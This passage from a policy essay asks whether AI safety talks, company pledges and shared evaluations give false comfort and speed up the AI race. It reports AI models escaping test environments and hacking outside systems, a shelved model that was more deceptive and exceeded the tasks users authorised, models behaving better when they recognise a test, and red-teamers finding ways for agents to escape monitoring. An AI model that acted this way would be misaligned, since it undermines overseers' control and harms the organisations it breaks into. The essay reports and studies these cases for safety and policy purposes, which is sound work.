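A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington wants to talk about safety partly to protect its lead. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also argued that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Bessent said in May that he didn't think the two countries would be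 having these discussions if China were ahead.

This suspicion makes false reassurance less likely in Beijing, but the talks could still speed up the race in another way. If Chinese leaders see each American safety proposal as an attempt to hold China back, the talks could strengthen the case for building domestic chips and models as quickly as possible. The four-step argument would not explain this acceleration, since no one would feel safer.

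## Safety pledges and shared evaluations among AI companies

A pledge by AI companies could reassure people more than talks between governments do, because the companies control the technology and can promise to change how they build it. On 29 September 2026, five days after the Washington summit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

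Apart from the signatures, the Accord fills a single page. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), companies that train and deploy the most capable models promise four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
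2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Before the companies made their promise about hacking, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

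The Accord has no penalties for violations. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race.

The outside auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", in the wording given by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 90 per cent of requests for help with chemical weapons. If the filter does so, the auditor can give it a clean report, even if letting through one request in ten is far too many. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's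 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so outsiders may never see the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, so the companies could be wary of using them to discuss the pace of AI development.

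### Whom the Accord reassured

Reassurance was one of the Accord's stated aims. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the idea was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). That confidence will be warranted if the controls work well, which nobody could know on the day of the signing.

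The people who sounded most satisfied with the Accord already opposed new rules, so it could not have persuaded them to stop pressing for limits. Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

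Most of those who had wanted more oversight still wanted it after the Accord. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", and told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the congressman Ro Khanna welcomed outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. In the same article, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the White House seemed to be showing that it had heard people's concerns without giving up its view that regulation hinders innovation.

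It is harder to judge whether the Accord reassured the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm, but the survey was published a week before the signing, so it can't show the Accord's effect.

### The Seoul commitments

An earlier pledge, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, went further on paper than the Accord. Sixteen companies signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Unlike anything in the Accord, this promise would require a company to stop in some circumstances, whatever its rivals did.

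The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then, twenty companies had signed. METR counted twelve with published frameworks in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That is more than a sceptic might have expected from a promise with no penalties, but the other eight had missed the deadline even though they only had to publish a document.

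The other promises were harder to check. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it published its first account of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, according to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google said it was honouring them. The commitments could be read either way because they asked for transparency but set no deadline for providing it after a launch.

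The promise to stop was the most vulnerable to competition. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Even so, OpenAI could relax its safeguards in the situation where a race is most dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic narrowed its own conditions for delaying a model.

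Anyone who read only the 2024 text might therefore have overestimated how firmly companies would hold back in 2026. The changes are also evidence that the companies were responding to rivals. Nothing in them suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic had come to think the technology was safer because of the pledges.

Companies' record on an earlier set of pledges was also uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used public information from sixteen companies to score them on promises that the Biden administration began collecting in 2023. The average score was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, although some may have had good security that they did not describe publicly.

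### How shared evaluations work

Unlike a pledge, a shared evaluation can provide evidence about a particular model. The tester needs access to the model, a set of tasks that would reveal a danger, and an agreement about who sees the results. Access matters most, because a tester who has only the public version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it.

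In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, and each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could see more. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more but made more mistakes.

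These results gave each company reasons for concern about its own products, so the exercise is a poor example of mutual reassurance. It also didn't make the two companies less competitive. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, although OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that this was unrelated to the exercise.

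National institutes also test models together. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers tried publicly known methods of getting around its safeguards, and most attempts worked. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November, calling them preliminary because their time and resources had been limited. Someone who knew only that two governments had tested the model might have assumed its safeguards held.

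Some joint exercises are meant to improve testing methods rather than to judge a model. In July 2025, institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested AI agents together mainly to learn how to run such tests. Differences in method can change the results, so countries need this work before they can trust one another's findings. But people who see a headline about a joint test could easily think officials had approved the agents.

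By 2026, testing before release had become more common. The newsletter Superintelligence describes new agreements between the American institute and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a parallel agreement between Microsoft and the British institute. The American government also finalised a voluntary framework for the most capable models in August but, according to the Center for American Progress, declined to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Until the government publishes the framework, outsiders can't tell what a review under it covers, so they can't judge how much reassurance to take from one.

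### What a clean result establishes

Treating a failure to find a danger as proof that it isn't there can lead to overconfidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators see a 20 per cent chance that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Their test detects this ability 60 per cent of the time when a model has it, and never gives a false alarm. A clean result should then lower their estimate to about 9 per cent. But a minister who believes that the test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models would lower the estimate to about 1 per cent. Of that 19-point drop, 11 points are warranted reassurance and 8 are false.

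If a rival company runs a test that is just as sensitive but has different blind spots, another clean result should lower the estimate from 9 to about 4 per cent, but if the blind spots are the same, the estimate should not change. In either case, the minister may find two clean results twice as reassuring as one. The benefit of different blind spots is a good argument for letting testers design their own tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, instead of agreeing on a common set.

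Even a good test can miss rare failures. If an AI agent completes 1,000 realistic test tasks without breaking into another system, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident only that it would break in during fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such tasks. An agent that performs a million tasks a day could still break in almost 3,000 times a day.

Overconfidence can also arise because a result covers one model at one date. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings in August 2025, they had released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, respectively, and the exercise covered neither. A company can also make an old model more dangerous without changing it, for example by giving it access to the internet or to a user's bank account.

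Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Technical staff know about these problems and usually describe them in their reports, but ministers, legislators and even company directors may hear only that a model passed.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. This should reduce the problem of dated results, because an assessor who stays can examine successive models, including unreleased ones.

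Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff similar access to its own employees, and compared the staff to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

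The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. An examiner reports to a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only tell the company and the public what it has found. Readers could also overlook the agreed scope and conclude that outsiders had found OpenAI safe, even if the assessor had examined only how it monitors its agents and not, for example, the risk from biological weapons.

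Early results suggest that giving outside researchers deep access can make a company safer. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR describes how one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

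An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI's existing monitoring worked as intended might have missed the unmonitored training runs, because the system didn't cover them. The researchers found the gap because they were looking for dangers rather than only checking compliance. Since OpenAI closed the gap, people have good reason to feel safer, at least about that danger.

### Launches that went ahead and one that did not

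If evaluations encourage racing, we would expect companies to sometimes cite a reassuring result as a reason to proceed. OpenAI did this in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Its researchers first trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even then, it was less capable in these areas than o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that these results contributed to the decision to release the models.

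This shows that a clean result can speed up a launch, but not that the result misled anyone. OpenAI had delayed the release to run more safety tests, and its researchers had looked for the worst case. Without the tests, the company might have released the models sooner or not at all.

More worryingly, the decision relied partly on the researchers' finding that gpt-oss was at most marginally more capable in biology than models people could already download. Each developer can reasonably make this argument about its rivals' latest models, but small increases compound. Ten releases that each increase a dangerous ability by 5 per cent raise it by about 63 per cent, even though each release passes the comparison.

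There is less evidence that pledges have encouraged launches. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI unveiled a range of more independent AI products, including a personal assistant, according to Basu. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres. But OpenAI must have planned its event well before the signing, and Trump had long favoured building data centres quickly. No company appears to have cited the Accord as a reason to release a model sooner.

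The clearest evidence of restraint also came that week. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

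OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is a strong counterexample to the idea that safety testing mainly provides comfort. The company had an obvious commercial reason to release the model, and no law stopped it. But it had tests that could produce unfavorable results, and it used a standard to decide how to act on them. The decision can't be credited to the Accord, because OpenAI made it before signing.

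The case is weaker evidence of pacing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. If matching the previous model's scores is roughly the standard, it stops a new model from behaving worse than the last one. But a more capable model that misbehaves equally often can do more damage each time.

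OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company benefits from being seen as careful, so outside confirmation would make the statement more convincing. Embedded assessors could record when a model was ready except for those requirements and how long the company then held it back. They could also check whether OpenAI used the time to make the model safer or moved its computing power to the next model.

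Other signs of restraint are ambiguous. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people at the company saw the danger but lacked the power to make others act. The board committee required by the Accord could help if warnings reach it and its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

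Companies are also candid about the danger when they have a legal reason to be. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Its leaders do not seem to need false reassurance to keep developing the technology.

### Do pledges weaken the case for law?

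Safety pledges may affect legislation more than they affect model launches. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation most when every company in an industry had joined, and most leading American developers have signed the Accord.

The Accord leaves open whether its steps should become law. It says that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and the companies say they will carry out the steps whether or not a law requires them. The companies' 2023 pledges to the White House, by contrast, treated legislation as the expected next stage. They were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count*, which warned that American legislation might take a long time.

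The administration treated the Accord as an alternative to regulation. The United States would stick to self-regulation after the signing, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On the same day, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Sacks argued that companies that neglected security would be punished under security laws, and safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

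But Trump already opposed regulation, so the Accord only gave him a better answer to people who wanted regulation. That is closer to political cover than to false reassurance, unless he sincerely believes the companies' promises have made a law unnecessary.

Pledges can also make laws easier to pass, because a company that already keeps its promises has little to lose from a law that binds less careful rivals. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener defended a bill on catastrophic AI risks by arguing that it only required large companies to do what they had already promised. The governor vetoed that bill, but a year later he signed another by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks much like the ones companies had promised in Seoul. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it wrote existing practice into law.

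The same may be happening with audits. The News International reports that draft state and federal rules also include outside auditing, and that California passed the first law on audit standards in the same month as the Accord. Khanna responded to the Accord by asking for a stronger version.

Companies have also proposed rules. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). At a G7 meeting that summer, AI executives suggested that governments and companies share some oversight through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable.

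The bigger risk may be that pledges narrow legislation instead of preventing it. For a legislator who wants a bill that can pass, the obvious starting point is the frameworks, audits and board oversight that companies already accept. Gan points out that turning the Accord's four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed. Voters might then see a new AI law and assume it had dealt with the race.

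The Accord hasn't stopped members of Congress from addressing the speed of AI development so far. By early December 2026, they had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If the bills come to a vote, the debates will show whether opponents cite the Accord as a reason to reject them, and whether that persuades any undecided members.

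## How a dialogue could avoid giving false comfort

The four-step argument doesn't apply to a dialogue if any one of its claims is false for that dialogue. The designers could keep people's view of the danger accurate, stop reassured governments or companies from speeding up, or make sure the dialogue reduces the danger by as much as people believe it has.

Matthew Gentzel considered a similar problem with nuclear weapons in *Countering Competitive Risk Compensation* (2023), an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Gentzel disagrees with some experts' view that rivals will cancel out almost any reduction in risk by behaving more aggressively. He expects little compensation when leaders don't notice a safety measure, have no reason to respond to it, or can't respond. Heads of state can almost always respond, so Gentzel also recommends measures that can work even if they do. These include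 credible communication, offers that depend on what the other side does, and independent bodies that pass on information.

### Keeping perceived risk accurate

Testers could begin every report with a list of what they did not test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister estimates a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe from each of three dangers: biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A joint evaluation covers biological weapons and hacking, and the results justify lowering those two estimates to 1 per cent each. The total should fall from about 9 per cent to about 5 per cent, but a minister who thinks the evaluation covered all three dangers will lower it to about 3 per cent.

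A detailed list of untested dangers could show attackers where to look, though testers can name a danger without describing their methods. The main objection is that nobody reads caveats. The carbon tax experiments offer some hope that people will heed them, because support for the tax held up when researchers explained plainly how little the green default would achieve.

Absolute estimates of risk would also help, since "twice as safe" means little to someone who doesn't know how dangerous AI was before. Gentzel points out that we can't tell from history whether the risk of nuclear war has been 2 per cent a year or 0.1 per cent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1945 to 2023 would be about 21 per cent at the higher figure and 92 per cent at the lower, so its absence is compatible with both. Halving the higher risk would still leave it ten times the lower one.

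Any estimate of the risk from AI would rest on judgement, so a leader could quote whichever expert was least worried. Publishing the full range, with the reasons for the highest and lowest figures, would make this harder. But experts may be less frank if their dissent becomes public. Xiao wants them to have places where they can disagree openly without later finding it harder to travel or join academic exchanges. Anonymous estimates would protect them, although readers would not know who gave each figure.

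Every finding also needs a date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an evaluation as a snapshot and suggests when to test again, for example after a developer connects a model to web search or outsiders discover a new way to draw out its abilities. Participants in a dialogue could agree that results expire when any such change occurs. Retesting would take time, as the institute expects its quickest tests to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and its most thorough ones to take several weeks. Companies might object that they update their models too often for any result to stay valid, but the public should be told if that is true.

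Finally, testers can refuse to certify a system as safe. The UK AI Safety Institute warned in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that its tests are not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It later explained that the science is too young for certification.

The institute says it isn't responsible for deciding whether to release the model, which leaves that decision to a company that profits from releasing it. The company can also advertise that a government tested its model, and customers may take this as approval. A testing agreement could require any such advertising to mention what the testers left out, but companies that get neither a certificate nor good publicity may be less willing to give testers access.

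Accurate reports will sometimes be alarming, and alarm about the technology can turn into fear of the rival. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, Chinese officials worried about American hacking tools. A warning about an accident is less likely to cause such fear. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, and letting the Chinese delegation ask questions. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack, so the briefing would not have to portray either country as the enemy.

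Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute objects to stark warnings for a different reason. He thinks the American focus on catastrophic risk is counterproductive because it makes it easier for China to win over other countries with a more positive vision of AI. That harm is mainly diplomatic, but American officials may care about it a great deal.

### Keeping comfort from turning into speed

Governments could agree in advance on what would make them slow down, so they would have a commitment to keep even if they later felt reassured. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast to go. Wagman suggests watching for early signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or a company's use of computing power rising unusually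 fast. If these signs appeared, specified development steps would slow or pause before a model reached a dangerous capability.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds specifically for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to deploying existing AI. This should cost the company less than a complete pause, because its hardware could still earn money.

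The United States and China have some basis for agreeing on what should trigger pacing. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing, and it took that phrase from a post by China's state television. Scientists from both countries have already proposed red lines, including AI that copies itself without human help or deceives regulators, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

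But Gentzel warns that a clear red line can encourage a rival to race up to it. If a pause begins when AI does 80 per cent of a laboratory's research, the laboratory has little reason to slow down at 79. Several thresholds would help, such as reporting at 40 per cent, outside inspection at 60 and a pause at 80. A vague threshold would leave no exact line to race towards, but each side could deny having crossed it.

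A trigger that nobody enforces could be worse than no trigger, because people would assume AI development had a brake. Wagman proposes making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that complying becomes the better strategy. The tools for this are still immature. IFP recommends that the American government and industry develop them together and build a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Until these tools work, governments that announce a trigger should admit that they can't check whether the other side is respecting it.

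Pledges could also expire unless the signatories renew them. The Seoul commitments, for example, could have lasted one year, with renewal requiring each company to publish evidence that it had kept its promises. Companies that had missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, or weakened their conditions for stopping, would then have had to explain this before signing again. Expiring pledges would require frequent negotiation, and a pledge between governments might expire during a trade dispute, when neither side wants to renew it. Renewal should depend on evidence because it could otherwise become a formality that produces reassuring headlines every year.

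Sharing information about unreleased models would also help, because a company can secretly abandon pacing if its rivals see only its public releases. IFP wants companies to publish how far AI has automated their research. However, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that a laboratory that reports its failures bears the burden while everyone benefits, and may reveal weaknesses to attackers.

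Openness can also threaten the weaker side. In Gentzel's nuclear example, a country with a small arsenal depends more on secrecy to protect that arsenal. A Chinese company with fewer chips might want to keep its most efficient training methods secret for the same reason. Openness carries another danger in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where both sides may discover they are nearly level and cut safety to win.

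An independent body could reduce these problems by collecting the details and telling each government only whether a rival had crossed an agreed threshold. Usually, this would reveal little about the gap between them. But if both crossed it in the same month, they would learn that the race was close just when the technology had become more dangerous.

Legislators worried about AI can guard against crowding out by withholding praise for a dialogue until the government strengthens oversight at home. They could ask, for example, for the budget of at least $84 million a year that IFP recommends for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a similar condition in 1963, though for the opposite purpose, when they supported the test ban only with safeguards that kept weapons work going. Legislators would have less leverage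 than the Joint Chiefs, because a dialogue without a treaty doesn't need legislators' votes.

### Making the reassurance warranted

A dialogue could make AI safer through what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks from its own AI because this serves its national interest, whatever the other does. The countries also share methods of testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control. If these exchanges seem too risky, officials can discuss general approaches to testing instead.

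Suppose an exchange produced a technique that made models 25 per cent safer, as in Sheehan's example. A 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would fall to 15 per cent if nobody sped up development. If faster development offset a third of the gain, which is near the top of the range in Gan's model, the risk would still fall to about 17 per cent.

The Center for American Progress wants both governments to commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and control. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open models safer for people everywhere.

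RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, because methods that make AI safer often make it more capable too. Developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods eventually, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

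RAND also warns of risk compensation, and compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes" that let people drive faster. American officials once decided against sharing nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Making AI more reliable might likewise encourage China to put it into military systems before it is reliable enough.

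RAND suggests starting with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined required some form of it.

Non-technical subjects are safer to discuss but may be more likely to produce false comfort. A shared reporting framework gives away little technology, but it does less to make a model safer than a working technical method does. In either case, the public may hear only that the two countries are "cooperating on AI safety." RAND acknowledges that some non-technical cooperation could also encourage faster development.

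The better choice depends partly on whether Chinese developers are holding back because they don't trust their systems. If they are, the Pakistani case is a close parallel.

Someone also has to check that developers use what they learn. Sheehan accepts that a side may clearly understand a risk and still not act on it. The joint technical working group that Xiao proposes would meet regularly, so it could be a place to ask for evidence. For example, each side could report how often its AI agents escaped a test environment before and after it adopted a new safeguard. A fall from 10 escapes per 1,000 runs to 2 would be much stronger evidence than a promise to take the problem seriously.

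Some checks wouldn't require cooperation. Many Chinese companies release open models, so American testers can examine how those models behave, though not how the companies monitor their own agents. Chinese testers would need permission to examine closed American models in the same depth, and American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying them would be reluctant to give it.

Following Gentzel's point about measures that go unnoticed, engineers could also share safety methods quietly. If they exchanged a better way to monitor AI agents without a summit or a press release, legislators and voters would have no headline to reassure them. But leaders would get no credit for the exchange, and outsiders couldn't check whether it had achieved anything. Secrecy can also create fear. Quiet sharing therefore suits narrow technical fixes better than a whole dialogue.

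Gentzel also expects less compensation when a measure protects people decision-makers don't consider. A dialogue could help hospitals and water companies in both countries repair vulnerable software. An AI company bears little of the harm from an attack on a foreign hospital, so this protection would give it little reason to speed up. A government that cares about the hospitals might still relax. Better hospital software also would not keep AI under human control.

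### A joint statement, rewritten

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the September dialogue, the incident channel and a further exchange by November in three sentences. The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* also quotes, was almost identical. Neither described what problems remained or what would make either country slow down.

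A version less likely to give false comfort might read as follows. The estimates, deadlines and commitments are invented.

> The United States and China will hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These steps do not make any AI system safer by themselves, and we have not agreed on any general limit on the speed of AI development. This year, models from companies in both countries acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that more capable models will remain under human control. Our experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years range from 1 to 20 per cent, and we are publishing their reasons. If a model copies itself to outside computers without permission, or testers find that it has hidden a dangerous ability from them, its developer will pause training and its government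 will inform the other within 72 hours. Training will resume only when independent testers report that the developer has fixed the problem. We cannot yet verify that every developer will comply. This statement reflects what we knew in September 2026. It will expire in March 2027 unless we renew it after publishing a record of incidents and pauses.

The sentence about speed in the first paragraph should be the easiest to accept. It is true, commits nobody to anything, and fits Trump's opposition to slowing down. Including it would also make the talks harder for a legislator to present as a substitute for a law. The likely objection is that leaders hold summits to announce achievements, and this sentence draws attention to something they did not achieve.

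Recent events support the second paragraph. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, lists Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. It would be less embarrassing for the two governments to admit this together than alone, but each might still fear that the other would use the admission against its companies.

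The pause would be the hardest part to negotiate, although companies have already done something similar voluntarily. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the July incidents and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Under the rewritten statement, a developer could not decide alone to restart. The statement's trigger for hidden abilities would miss any model that hides them successfully.

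If the governments rejected the pause, they could delete the third paragraph and keep the rest. The remaining text would not slow anyone down, but it would not mislead readers about that.

### Whether to insist on limits

The strongest objection to demanding limits is that doing so might prevent any talks. Bessent ruled out a pause shortly before the September talks because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause." Welch expected little from the Washington summit but thought even modest talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination.

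The history of nuclear weapon locks offers some support for this patience. RAND finds that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made cooperation on the locks easier, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. The American and Chinese governments also have subjects they could start with. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of AI risk they tracked except privacy.

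The Center for American Progress didn't expect an agreement in September, but wanted American officials to ask outright whether China would consider ways of pacing AI. The question seems worth asking, since Bessent's objection to a pause rested on what China would do. A refusal would at least stop people from assuming that an agreement was close. The two governments announced an incident channel and another meeting, as the think tank had recommended, but no definition of a threat that would require pacing.

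Supporters of talks disagree more sharply about bargaining. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual one. Sheehan doesn't want the dialogue used for bargaining, and says the United States should walk away if China only wants to trade safety promises for looser chip controls. Sheehan's rule makes sense for exchanging safety methods, which each side should want to use anyway. It is harder to apply to limits on the speed of AI development, because a country that gives up a possible advantage will want something in return.

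NATO tried an approach like Salib's in 1979, when it offered to negotiate deep cuts in medium-range missiles and threatened to deploy better ones if the talks failed. It got a treaty, but four years after the new missiles began to arrive in Europe. Gentzel thinks the Soviet Union may have delayed because it hoped Western peace movements would stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. China might similarly wait to see whether public pressure slows American companies.

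A threat could also end the talks before they produced anything. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before they meet, and Chinese officials already suspect that safety proposals are a way to contain their country. It would be safer to begin with technical exchanges, describe them publicly as only that, and negotiate limits separately. Even then, a breakdown in one set of talks could easily end the other.
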